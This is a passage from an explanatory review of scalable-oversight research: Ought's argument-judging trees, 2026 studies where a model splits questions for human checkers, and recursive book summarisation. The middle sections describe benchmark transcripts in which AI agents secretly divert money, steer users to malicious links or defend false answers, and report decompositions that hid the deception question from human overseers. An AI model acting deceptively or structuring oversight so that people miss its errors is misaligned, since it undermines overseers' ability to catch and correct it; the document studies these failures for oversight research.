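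Depth 2 was not clearly better than depth 1 either. It accepted one more true claim and one fewer false one, but needed about four and a half times as many judgements. The experiment also favoured depth 2 in some ways. The experts, who were Ought employees and knew the purpose of the experiment, had instructions to pick claims that suited depth-2 trees. Judges of the top join could see up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1, although some of the extra text was standard wording that added no information. Many people also judged several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to avoid this and threw out the answers of anyone who reported knowing too much, but some judges may still have had more context than Ought intended.

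### Judges who disagreed

People often gave very different probabilities for the same step, rather than making the occasional mistakes that Ought had expected ensembling to smooth out. They also tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average probability was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Some true claims seemed obvious to everyone, but no false claim was as obviously false.

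This probably explains why the best rule at depth 2 used the first percentile. Each step had between seven and eight judgements on average, so the first percentile was almost the same as the lowest rating. In effect, the rule rejected a claim if any of about 32 judges rated any step below roughly 23%, whereas a majority vote would have overruled a lone sceptic. Relying on the lowest rating makes up for the other judges' leniency, but it also makes the rule stricter for steps with more judges, since the lowest of fifteen ratings tends to be lower than the lowest of four. The number of judges did vary from step to step.

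Strong objections were good evidence that a claim was false. In nine of the trees for false claims, at least one step had a 25th percentile below 25%, meaning that roughly a quarter of its judges thought it very weak. This happened in only one tree for a true claim. But the other 16 false claims drew no such objection, so by this standard the judges found some bad arguments but missed most of them.

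Ought thought the instructions might have been unclear and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Clearer instructions would help if people disagreed because they understood the question differently, but would help less if the step itself didn't contain enough information.

### What went wrong

Ought looked through the depth-2 trees, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, to see why verdicts were wrong. It counted 12 true claims rejected and nine false claims accepted. However, the precision of 0.60 for the same settings implies that eight false claims were accepted (12 of the 20 accepted claims were true), since nine would give 0.57. The table shows the reasons Ought assigned, and some trees appear in several rows.

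| Mistake | Reason | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted | Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 |
| | A step was too complex | 8 |
| | The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| | The claim wasn't necessarily false | 3 |
| | The rebuttals were poor | 2 |
| True claim rejected | The evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 |
| | The truth of the claim was ambiguous | 5 |
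| | The tree didn't give clear enough evidence | 3 |
| | The claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 |
| | The subclaims were too specific | 3 |

Some of these problems have causes other than divided judgement. In eight trees, the claim may not have been clearly true or false, so the judges' verdicts might have been reasonable. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees also contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections of true claims. For example, a subclaim that says more than the argument needs is harder to support with a quotation, and under the weakest-link rule, the whole claim fails if that subclaim does. The same judges would presumably have done better with better trees. But two of the problems come directly from what a judge of one step can't see.

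### Quotations that mean something else in the review

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described a film about "slumming brats". A judge who read only these quotations could easily picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as anyone who read the whole review could tell. It mentions, for example, that one of the group is a college graduate.

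Ought describes the general problem with probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review. The quotation alone makes the claim look likely, but the rest of the review makes it very unlikely:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The vertical line means "given", so the first expression is the probability of the claim given only the quotation. A judge who sees only q and answers 60% has reasoned correctly, but the answer is misleading because the judge hasn't seen t.

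The rebuttals were supposed to supply the missing context, but they were limited to 200 characters. Sometimes a 300-character quotation would have been enough. In other cases, the relevant remarks were scattered over a review that might be 5,000 characters long. For the probability that a claim is true to fall from 60% to 10%, the rest of the review has to favour "false" over "true" by 13.5 to 1. Four independent hints, each twice as likely to appear if the claim is false, would bring the probability below 9%. If only one fits into the rebuttal, the judge should still say 43%, well above the 23% threshold that worked best at depth 2.

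The judges here need to see more of the review, or they need an expert who can condense the four hints into one statement they have reason to trust. Asking more judges doesn't help, since they would all reason from the same quotations.

Irony and figurative language caused some of the trouble, because the literal reading seemed more plausible out of context. Engineering reports contain less irony than film reviews, but their passages can also be misread out of context. If the bridge report calls a beam "acceptable", the meaning may depend on a definition forty pages earlier.

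### Evidence that nobody can quote

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the whole world even though China had banned the film. The expert supported it with four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
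- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

All four subclaims could be true while the claim is false, because none of them specifies what the reviewer was glad to see spreading, which was the film's artistic treatment of history. Politics comes up three times in the subclaims and excitement once, and the judges inferred the connection themselves.

This is a boundary error, because the fault lies in how the subclaims fit together. Unlike the judges in the activist example, the judges of this join could have noticed the gap by comparing the wording of the claim with that of the fourth subclaim. Ought attributes the failure partly to the complexity of the step, which was short but required people to weigh fine differences in phrasing. It found that a step of this kind contributed to eight of the false positives.

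The second expert couldn't point out the gap either, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation from the review, and there was no sentence to quote. The best available rebuttal might have been a passage praising the film's artistry, but a reviewer can admire the artistry and also be glad about the politics.

Ought proposed letting experts make their own claims in rebuttals, backed by quotations and open to further rebuttals. The second expert could then have written that none of the subclaims shows that the reviewer is glad about the political statement. A judge can check this by reading four sentences. A claim that the reviewer never expresses such a view would be much harder to check. One quotation could refute it, but confirming it requires reading the entire review. The judge would therefore have to trust the expert, divide the search among other people, or treat a motivated opponent's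 failure to produce a counterexample as evidence.

### True claims with scattered support

Judges also rejected true claims because they lacked context. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs on the scenes that make a film avant-garde without ever calling it that. A few short quotations from those paragraphs may not give the same impression.

Ought gives the example of a paragraph from a review of a film about Ruth, a decent woman who puts up with small cruelties until she snaps. The paragraph describes an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a pickup truck that belches black smoke in front of her in traffic, and a man in a bar who seems nice until he gives away a plot twist in the new book she is reading. No single sentence is much evidence of the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. It is about 750 characters long, nearly four times the limit for quotations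 at depth 1.

If an expert quotes the sentence about the truck as evidence that the reviewer liked the film, a careful judge should object. The expert could instead make modest subclaims, such as that the reviewer describes Ruth's troubles sympathetically and in detail, and let the judge who combines them decide what they imply together. But that judge would see only a description of the paragraph's tone, not the paragraph itself, and would have to trust that the description was accurate.

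The same could happen with the bridge report. An experienced engineer might conclude from dozens of minor remarks that the inspectors did careful work. A checker who sees only one of those remarks would be right to say that it doesn't prove anything.

### Why larger trees would take more work

Ought proposed larger trees to address both kinds of mistake. More levels would leave room for indirect evidence, and simpler steps would be easier to judge. Ought expected that a tree of depth 5 could reliably settle more claims than one of depth 2, and hoped to move from single-page reviews to whole collections of books. It wanted people who knew nothing about a subject to eventually spot-check experts' arguments.

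A depth-2 tree in the experiment had one join at the top and about 3.2 subclaims, which gives the average of 4.2 steps. If every claim above the quotations had 3.2 subclaims, a depth-5 tree would have 1 + 3.2 + 3.2² + 3.2³ + 3.2⁴ steps, or about 152. At seven and a half judgements per step, one claim would take about 1,140 judgements, compared with 1,552 for all 49 depth-2 trees together. The number would be higher if rebuttals became claims with their own subtrees.

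More steps would also give judges more chances to reject a true claim under the weakest-link rule. Only 42% of true claims passed with an average of 4.2 steps, about what we would expect if each step independently passed 81% of the time. For 42% to pass with 152 steps, each step would have to pass 99.4% of the time. Simpler steps should produce fewer mistakes, but they would have to be much simpler to reach that rate, and the judges in this experiment disagreed about arguments with only a handful of steps.

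A deeper tree would help with the scattered hints in the activist example, because a different judge could look at each one. But a qualification could get lost at each extra level. When Ought published the results, it hadn't tried any of its proposed remedies and said it couldn't be confident they would work.

### How the experiments ended

The planned follow-ups never appeared, and the list of publications in Ought's *Updates* includes no later report on experiments in which people judged arguments in pieces. Ought later wrote that it had wrapped up its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before it published these results. It then built Elicit, originally a tool for making forecasts. Users could break a forecast into smaller questions, and Ought hoped that Elicit would eventually suggest the whole breakdown, so that people could examine parts of its reasoning even if they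 couldn't evaluate all of it. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) argues that going beyond human performance will probably take something like factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate, but calls them "yet unproven approaches".

By 2022, Ought was considering narrower questions, such as whether a medical study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. Elicit could divide this into whether the participants were blinded, whether there was a placebo, and finally whether a particular paragraph mentions one. Answering the last question takes much less context than judging the tone of a film review. To conclude that there was no placebo, the software still has to check every paragraph that might mention one, but this takes little effort when a model does the reading.

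Posting as stuhlmueller in a forum comment, Ought's founder still wondered how much of the disappointing results from debates with one or two turns came from small-context supervision itself, and how much from incidental choices about how people could interact with the models. The same doubt applies to the 2020 experiment, because Ought could have made different choices about the 200-character limit, the ban on rebuttals in the expert's own words and the weakest-link rule.

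*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong. In the only comment on the post, Wei Dai wrote that the experiments didn't seem very conclusive and that the promised further experiments hadn't followed. Dai asked whether this was the final update, what had happened, and what it implied about the viability of alignment methods based on factored cognition, but nobody replied.

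## A 2026 experiment in which a model split the questions and people answered some parts

In Ought's experiments, people divided the tasks themselves, and much of their effort went into working out how. A language model can now propose a division in seconds. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether people and AI together can give better answers than either gives alone. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split hard questions into subtasks, answer most of them and leave the rest to people.

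### How a question passed between the model and people

The questions came from eight collections, five of which test knowledge and reasoning: FACTS Search (facts that people can look up), QuALITY (long stories), BIG-Bench (puzzles), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (obscure academic problems). The other three contain records of what an AI assistant said or did, and the task is to judge whether its behaviour was suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, a tutor may be trying to get the user to click a dubious link or run unknown code. In Web of Lies, an assistant may be defending a false answer. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does office work and may be secretly pursuing a harmful second task. Splitting questions from these three collections is factored evaluation, because the answer is a judgement of something an AI system has already done. Splitting questions from the other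 five is factored generation.

GPT-5-mini first answered every question 20 times without splitting it. Xu and colleagues then picked the questions on which it was least confident, taking a tenth of each collection except BIG-Bench, from which they took a fifth. They used some of these to tune their methods and reported results on the other 122.

For each question, GPT-5-mini wrote a list of subtasks, answered every one, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. Subtasks rated 0.8 or higher had a green badge, and the participant could comment on them or leave them alone. Subtasks rated below 0.8 appeared in orange, and the participant had to answer them. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one, and no person checked this step. The main results use the majority of three participants' final answers.

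The 59 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They had qualified there as fact checkers but weren't experts in the subjects. They could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

On average, GPT-5-mini split a question into 8.86 subtasks and sent 1.77 of them (20%) to people. Its mean confidence was 0.94 for the subtasks it kept and 0.55 for those it sent. With three participants per question, people had to give about 5.3 answers, compared with three when they answered the whole question. Splitting therefore required about three quarters more human answers, even though the model did four fifths of the subtasks. Without the confidence threshold, people would have answered every subtask, giving nearly nine times as many answers as for whole questions.

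### Gains on some questions and losses on others

The table shows how many questions each method got right. The subtask counts are averages over a slightly larger set of 195 questions, which includes pilot rounds.

| Collection | Questions | Subtasks per question | Sent to people | Unassisted people | Divided question | Model alone, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 4.87 | 2.37 | 9 (45%) | 11 (55%) | 6 (30%) |
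| QuALITY | 16 | 6.93 | 0.03 | 6 (37.5%) | 10 (62.5%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 10.66 | 2.45 | 13 (28.3%) | 12 (26.1%) | 12 (26.1%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 7.07 | 1.50 | 6 (50%) | 1 (8.3%) | 4 (33.3%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 10.07 | 3.29 | 0 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 |
| Hidden Agenda | 7 | 9.90 | 0.40 | 4 (57.1%) | 0 | 6 (85.7%) |
| SHADE-Arena | 6 | 13.30 | 0.30 | 1 (16.7%) | 0 | 5 (83.3%) |
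| Web of Lies | 4 | 8.00 | 1.00 | 4 (100%) | 0 | 3 (75%) |
| All | 122 | 8.86 | 1.77 | 43 (35.2%) | 36 (29.5%) | 46 (37.7%) |

FACTS Search is the best case for dividing the work. Its questions often combine several facts, such as one asking for the politician who joined a BBC council in the same year as two other events. Someone can look up each fact separately. GPT-5-mini sent nearly half of these subtasks to people, who could search the web, and the combined results were better than those of either people or the model on the undivided questions.

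But the gain over unassisted people is only two questions, and most of the other differences are small too. On QuALITY, dividing the questions led to four more right answers. Even if it corrected four wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. For the loss of five questions on GPQA Diamond, the corresponding probability is at least one in sixteen.

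Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the results on the three deception sets. Unassisted people got nine of the 17 questions right, and the divided method got all nine of those wrong, which would happen by chance about once in 250 times. On the other questions, the divided method got 36 of 105 right and unassisted people got 34.

### How the deception question disappeared

In one Hidden Agenda conversation about gardening, the tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this conversation into ten subtasks on topics such as removing weeds, choosing groundcover and keeping cats away. None of the subtasks was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

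In a SHADE-Arena case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and verifying payments, answered all of them with high confidence, and sent none to a person. Again, none of the subtasks was about whether the agent was doing anything suspicious. In a Web of Lies case, GPT-5-mini did check the false claim the assistant was promoting, but the two subtasks it gave people were about sources and alternative motives, not about whether the assistant was being deceptive.

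This is a boundary error in which the split leaves out a step that the conclusion needs. It is as if the council had divided the bridge report into 64 checks of spelling and arithmetic and asked nobody whether the bridge could carry the lorries. The subtasks may all have good answers, so answering them more carefully wouldn't have helped.

The confidence threshold made it less likely that anyone would notice, because it sends a subtask to a person when the model doubts its answer, regardless of whether the subtask was worth asking. GPT-5-mini may have had good reason to be confident in its answers about groundcover. With this threshold, people had to answer fewer than one subtask in 20 on Hidden Agenda and about one in 40 on SHADE-Arena. Across the 306 transcripts in the three sets, the model's confidence in its answers to whole questions was hardly better than chance at separating right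 answers from wrong ones.

The division kept people away from the one question they could answer well, where they might have had something to add. On Hidden Agenda's larger test set, unassisted people did slightly better than GPT-5-mini (83.3% against 81.7%). They caught social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model was better at catching technical threats such as disguised links.

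Unlike Ought's judges in 2020, the participants had enough context. The interface showed them the original question beside the subtasks, so someone who read the gardening conversation could have spotted the link. But no subtask gave them an obvious place to report it, and GPT-5-mini wrote the final answer.

A score of zero on yes-or-no questions is strange, since guessing should get about half of them right. Even a system that always answered "no" would be right about the transcripts without deception, which made up about a third of each collection. The questions on which the model was least confident may all have involved deception. Some of the combined answers may also have been about gardening or payments and not included a yes or no.

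The undivided model got 14 of these 17 questions right. So GPT-5-mini could usually recognise suspicious behaviour when asked about it directly, and the failure came from how it handled the task in pieces.

### Missing steps and confident mistakes

Something similar happened with logic puzzles in BIG-Bench. Suppose Ann says that Bob is lying, Bob says that Cal is lying, and Cal says that Ann and Bob are both lying. Each statement is easy to write in logical notation, but it is hard to find the only combination that fits all three, in which Bob tells the truth and the other two lie. In some puzzles, GPT-5-mini made a subtask of translating each person's statement and rated its confidence at 1.00, but it left solving the puzzle to the final join, where nobody could help.

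A division can also fail when it covers the right steps but the model is confidently wrong about them. On some GPQA Diamond questions, GPT-5-mini rated its confidence in every subtask between 0.90 and 1.00, sent none to people, and reached a wrong final answer. Joining the answers could not catch such errors. Most of the failed questions required people to weigh several expert considerations together, such as the symmetry of a molecule and the ways to synthesise it. The one success was a chemical synthesis that proceeds reagent by reagent, so it splits naturally into steps.

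However, the unassisted score on GPQA Diamond may be too high, because the first option was the correct answer to every question. Participants picked the first option 38% of the time there, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice questions. Xu and colleagues reasonably say that this hardly affects their overall results, because GPQA Diamond is a small part of them. It could matter more in a comparison of 12 questions, where the score fell from 50% to 8.3%.

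### How much the division itself explains

GPT-5-mini chose the subtasks, answered most of them, decided which ones people had to answer, and combined the results. Unassisted people did none of this, so any of the four steps could explain a difference in results between the two methods.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks helped on QuALITY by directing people's attention to the relevant parts of a long story. But GPT-5-mini required a human answer to only 0.5% of the subtasks, or about one across all 30 stories, and the method got as many questions right as the model did without splitting them. The simplest explanation is that the model answered the questions and people changed little, although they were free to comment on its answers. If so, the gain over unassisted people shows that GPT-5-mini reads long stories better than they do, but is little evidence about divided human judgement.

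A few more conditions would have separated the causes. GPT-5-mini could have answered every subtask and combined the answers without any participants, to show what people added. People could have answered every subtask, to test the confidence threshold. A person could also have combined the answers. Experts could have written the subtasks for the same participants, to test the division itself. FACTS Search and Humanity's Last Exam are the only benchmarks on which the divided method beat both people and the model on undivided questions, and those results come from 31 questions.

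Xu and colleagues think the GPQA Diamond failures were due more to participants' lack of knowledge than to the structure of the task, and they suggest recruiting experts. This explanation is plausible for the subtasks given to people, but experts could not have corrected mistakes that the model did not show them.

### Where the paper contradicts itself

The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether participants saw the model's proposed answers. The methods section and the description of the interface say they did, but the results section says they answered the subtasks without seeing any model answers. The paper uses this second account to explain why delegation didn't seem to make people rely too much on the model.

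That finding is doubtful in any case. Xu and colleagues compared questions that the undivided model had answered correctly with those it had answered wrongly. If people were copying the model, delegation should have helped mainly with the first group, and it didn't. But 14 of the 46 questions in that group came from the deception sets, where every divided question failed. Without those sets, 52% of individual responses were right with delegation when the undivided model was right, and 21% when it was wrong. The published tables imply that unassisted people scored 35% to 45% on the first group and 16% to 20% on the second. So delegation helped more where the model was already right. Participants may have accepted its answers, or its answers may have determined the result.

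There are other discrepancies:

- The text says that both of the paper's methods for assisting people improved their accuracy on these hard questions. For delegation, the tables show a fall from 35.2% to 29.5%.
- The text says that people received 4.87 subtasks per FACTS Search question. According to the table, that is the total, and people received 2.37.
- The text gives the loss on BIG-Bench as 8.7 percentage points, but the accuracies printed beside it differ by 2.2.
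- Delegation is supposedly the only method that scored above zero on Humanity's Last Exam. The other kind of assistance, in which people saw the model's two likeliest answers, also got 18.2%.

None of this changes the failure on the deception sets, where the text and tables agree.

### Would fewer subtasks help?

Xu and colleagues suggest limiting each question to five or six subtasks, because people may lose track of how a larger number connect. They haven't tested this limit, and their data don't clearly support it. Results were good on FACTS Search, which had the fewest subtasks, but they also improved on Humanity's Last Exam with ten and were poor on GPQA Diamond with seven. A shorter list of subtasks about gardening would still not show how they connect.

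They also propose that the list always include the step that decides the answer, and that the model use different instructions for deception questions, so that it asks whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. This addresses the observed failure more directly. They also suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious parts highlighted, which would keep the context but divide the task less.

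### A second version that states the purpose

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), a team with several of the same members, tested a revised method in which the model stated the overall objective and explained how each subtask contributed to it. They used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, and measured its confidence by having it answer each subtask several times and counting how often the answers agreed. The model filled in the answers it was confident about, and people could edit those and answer the rest. The model then either split the unresolved subtasks further or wrote a combined answer, which a person reviewed, unlike in the earlier experiment.

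The study was also much larger, with 416 people and 3,957 questions from eight collections. It didn't select the questions on which the model was least confident. The researchers again used the most common answer among three people for each question. Accuracy was 64.5% with the subtasks and 62.5% without.

The collapse on deception didn't recur. On SHADE-Arena, accuracy was 72% with the subtasks, compared with about 61% for unassisted people. Stating the objective may have helped, but the model, the questions and the final review had changed too. Gemini 3 Flash alone also scored 72%, so people may have improved by accepting its judgement. The labels are also a problem. One transcript that counted as harmless contained the data theft the model had described, apparently because the label recorded whether the agent completed its secret task, not whether it behaved suspiciously. Xu and colleagues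 labelled their transcripts the same way.

The gain on FACTS Search didn't recur either. On 240 questions, accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. Shi and colleagues describe one question that asks for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain musician and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini 3 Flash reached the right answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, but the interface showed people only its subtasks. Three people each started from a different pre-filled fact and ended with a different wrong director. One started from the producer's birth year, which the model had given as 1909 with 100% confidence. That leads to a director born in 1969, such as Thomas Vinterberg, but Refn was born in 1970. Refn's name had come up in the first round but was rejected in the second.

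The most worrying result for oversight is that the subtasks made people less accurate on the questions that Gemini 3 Flash got wrong when it worked alone. Unassisted people answered 36.2% of these correctly, compared with 21.8% for people with the subtasks. On questions that the model got right, the subtasks raised people's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. The small overall gain therefore came with a large loss in people's ability to correct the model. A council that hires people to catch an AI system's mistakes should care more about the questions that the model got wrong.

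The pre-filled answers probably contributed to this. On CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs around the world, the model answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the person to answer, so people were mostly reviewing its work. In one example, people had to choose the better of two replies to a user worried about how streaming has changed art. The model created subtasks about which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and it favoured the same reply each time. It also noted that both replies reused the same standard text, but ignored this in its conclusion. All three unassisted people chose the other reply, which the original user preferred. All three people with the subtasks chose the reply the model favoured, and they took 57 to 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for people who worked alone.

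In another example, a user asks whether music can have bad effects, and one of the two replies ends with a question about a film the user has watched. The model checked whether the user's message mentions a film, found that it doesn't, and concluded that the remark was irrelevant. But the message came from a longer conversation that neither the model nor the participants could see, and the film may well have come up earlier. Shi and colleagues point out that we therefore can't be sure that those who disagreed with the original user made a mistake.

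They also warn that these comparisons don't prove that the subtasks caused the differences. They collected the data for each condition in a separate study, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. No other group seems to have repeated either experiment.

### Combining people's answers with a formula

In both experiments, a model chose the subtasks and wrote the combined answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) avoids this by dividing the possible answers to a multiple-choice question among specialists. If the randomly chosen specialist for a medical case is a cardiologist, they only have to say whether the diagnosis is the heart disease on the list. Specialists can't lose sight of the question's purpose, because each of them sees the whole question and judges one possible answer.

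Most of the specialists' answers will be "no", which rules out one option without identifying the right one. If there are K options, and an AI system avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of these cases, its estimated accuracy is

(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

For example, a system that avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of four-option questions has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%.

This method also requires more judgements. To make the estimate as precise as one based on full answers, the researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many, where A is the system's accuracy. At 70% accuracy with four options, that is almost four times as many. The formula also assumes that the specialists are right when they reject an option. And it estimates how often a system is right across many questions, so the council couldn't use it to decide whether to accept one particular report.

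## Training a model on feedback about parts: book summaries

The 2018 proposals also included training a model on people's judgements of small parts until it could do the large task. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with GPT-3 and whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Novels suit this approach because anyone can judge a summary of one page, but hardly anyone has time to judge summaries of hundreds of books.

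### Cutting up a novel

A simple program, rather than the model or a person, splits the book into sections of around 600 tokens (roughly 450 words), preferably at chapter breaks. The model summarises each section in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result in at most 192 tokens. This continues until only one summary is left. An average book needs about 200 section summaries, about 20 summaries that combine those, and a few more at higher levels.

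Paid workers (labellers) first wrote summaries for single steps, and the model learned to imitate them. Later, the labellers read the text for one step and picked the better of two summaries written by the model. Wu and colleagues used these choices for reward modelling. At a join, the labellers read only the model's summaries of the sections. They judged against these whether the new summary was accurate, covered what mattered and made sense.

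So the model does factored generation and the labellers do factored evaluation. People saw only their own step, with one exception. Labellers usually worked through the opening sections of a book in one sitting, so they had read more of it than the model had when it summarised each section.

### Where the saving came from

A labeller took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour to summarise it. This was over 50 times as long as a single step. In the time that labellers needed for 100,000 summaries and comparisons of single steps, they could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

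Dividing the book doesn't save this time by itself. A labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read a section and 4 minutes to summarise it, so 200 sections would take nearly 22 hours, not counting the time to join the summaries. People saved time because they worked on only a sample of the steps, while the model wrote all the summaries below the step they were judging.

Labellers also took less time to judge summaries than to write them, at 1.8 minutes per comparison, including the reading, when they compared several summaries of the same text, and 6.5 minutes to read a section and write a summary. After training on 10,000 to 20,000 written summaries, the model improved more from further comparisons than from the same number of further written summaries.

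People may be able to do fewer checks by judging steps from only part of the tree. Wu and colleagues trained one version of the model only on the first join of each book and the 10 to 13 sections below it, about 6% of an average book. It summarised whole books about as well as a version trained on steps from the entire tree. Feedback on this small part carried over to the rest, but the result may also mean that the model learned little from feedback on higher joins. The last version trained on the entire tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues couldn't explain why or rule out a bug.

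### Showing earlier summaries to later steps

A section from the middle of a novel can be hard to follow if you haven't read the beginning. The program therefore gave the model earlier summaries from the same level along with the text. For pages 5 and 6, for example, the model also received the end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. This helped in early tests.

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, which limited how many earlier summaries could be included. A 600-token section and room for the new summary left about 1,300 tokens, enough for ten earlier summaries of the maximum length or twenty of half that length. By the end of a book, the model therefore had summaries of only the last 5% to 10% of it. At the joins, where the input was longer, there was sometimes room for only one earlier summary. Including the original text of earlier pages instead made the results worse, because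 so little of it fitted.

This arrangement also makes the steps depend on each other. The model can't summarise section 50 before section 49, and a mistake in one summary becomes part of the context for the next. The context also never comes from later in the book, so the summary of chapter 2 of a detective story may leave out a detail that turns out in chapter 30 to be the vital clue.

### What people who had read the books thought

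For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen in training. Two labellers read each book. Each wrote a summary and rated, from 1 to 7, the other's summary and several by the model. The reading alone took more than 960 hours in total.

In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, so roughly four in five got a 4 or less. The average human summary scored about 6.

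Wu and colleagues say the summaries often read like a list of events instead of a coherent account. The model also mixed up characters, missed the main point of some books and gave too much space to the early chapters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

Some of the printed examples look like boundary errors. In Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom*, the narrator's brother Nana becomes addicted to painkillers and dies of an overdose. In the model's summary, her brother "Buzz" dies of an overdose in the first paragraph and Nana dies of one in the second. Presumably he goes by different names in different parts of the book, and the join receives only the summaries, which don't show that Buzz and Nana are the same person.

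In Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant*, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In the model's summary, the crash kills her friend Mo, but Mo later attends a wedding and notices that her mother is standing alone. A labeller who hadn't read the book could see that something was wrong, because Mo appears after her death, but couldn't tell from the summary that Finn was the one who died.

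Lost context can also cause a mistake in a single leaf. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

Wu and colleagues expect the most trouble with information that is spread thinly across a book, such as small signs of growing resentment between two characters. Each sign is too minor to include in its chapter's summary, so the final summary of the book omits the theme even if every chapter summary is good. Ought's judges had the same difficulty with evidence that nobody could quote.

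The model's summaries of non-fiction got higher ratings than its summaries of fiction. Only six of the 40 books were non-fiction, but their summaries ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating. Wu and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence, but it makes sense if the chapters of a factual book depend less on each other than those of a novel. A bridge report might then be easier to divide than a detective story, although an engineer reading its summary needs more than the general idea.

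### Good marks for steps and poor marks for books

People rated whole-book summaries significantly lower than any kind of single step, including the last join, which produces the summary of the whole book. They apparently thought better of such summaries when comparing them with the summaries being joined than with the book itself.

This isn't surprising, because the labellers were told to judge each summary only against its direct input. If a section summary says that Mo died, a chapter summary that repeats this is accurate by that standard, and training rewards the model for it. Training also treated each step separately, so when an error in a leaf spoiled the summary of the whole book, the model didn't lose reward for the leaf.

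Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers use the lower-level summaries as an aid and consult the book when the summaries were confusing. They decided against this because GPT-3 couldn't take in enough text and because the approach would have complicated the software and made the labellers' work harder.

Training the higher joins was also difficult because the model learned to merge summaries that an earlier version had written. After training, it wrote different summaries and had to merge texts unlike those it had practised on. The problem gets worse towards the top of the tree, where the input has passed through more steps. Extra training on the leaves generally led to better summaries one level up.

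Labellers also agreed with each other less often when they found the summaries they had to work from less coherent. So errors that reach a join can make human judgement of that join less reliable when it is most needed. The formulas for the bridge report use the same checker error rate at every step, which is probably too optimistic if some of the conclusions that reach the joins are muddled.

A small side experiment suggests how much it helps to tell each step the purpose of the whole task. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and films and ran the summarising procedure in two ways. In one version, every step was instructed to answer the question or pass on relevant information. In the other, the steps produced an ordinary summary. The final text correctly answered 29 questions in the first version and 10 in the second. The researchers marked the answers themselves, and some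 questions seemed to belong to other books. Still, the result is what we would expect if a leaf keeps a detail only when there is a reason to. But the method takes a lot of work, because each new question needs another pass through the entire tree.

### Models that can read the whole book

GPT-3 could see less than 2% of an average novel at a time. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, mention that Google's Gemini models can reportedly take in up to 2 million tokens, enough for about sixteen such novels. Such a model doesn't have to divide a book to summarise it, which removes one source of boundary errors. But a person still needs 12 hours to check the summary against the book, so the reason for dividing the checking remains.

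Giving a model a whole book at once also doesn't guarantee a good summary. Ou and Lapata gave Llama 3.1, which has room for 128,000 tokens, as much of each book as would fit. The resulting summaries matched expert-written ones less well than the summaries it built from parts did. The test was slightly unfair to whole-book reading, because the books averaged 133,000 tokens and whatever didn't fit was left out. Researchers still divide texts that are too long for their models. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) either merges summaries of the parts, as Wu and colleagues did, or has the model update a running summary as it goes through the book. *BooookScore* (2023) found that merging gives more coherent summaries, though they may contain less detail.

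Ou and Lapata tried to reduce merging errors by bringing back some of the original text. In their best method, a second program picks important sentences from each part of the book, and the model receives these sentences along with the summaries it has to merge. If one summary calls a man Buzz and another calls him Nana, a sentence from the book might show that both names refer to the same person.

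They checked the results by hand for one novel, splitting each summary into single claims and looking for them in the book.

| What the model received when merging | Correct | Contradicted by the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries and original sentences | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Summaries only | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Original sentences only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

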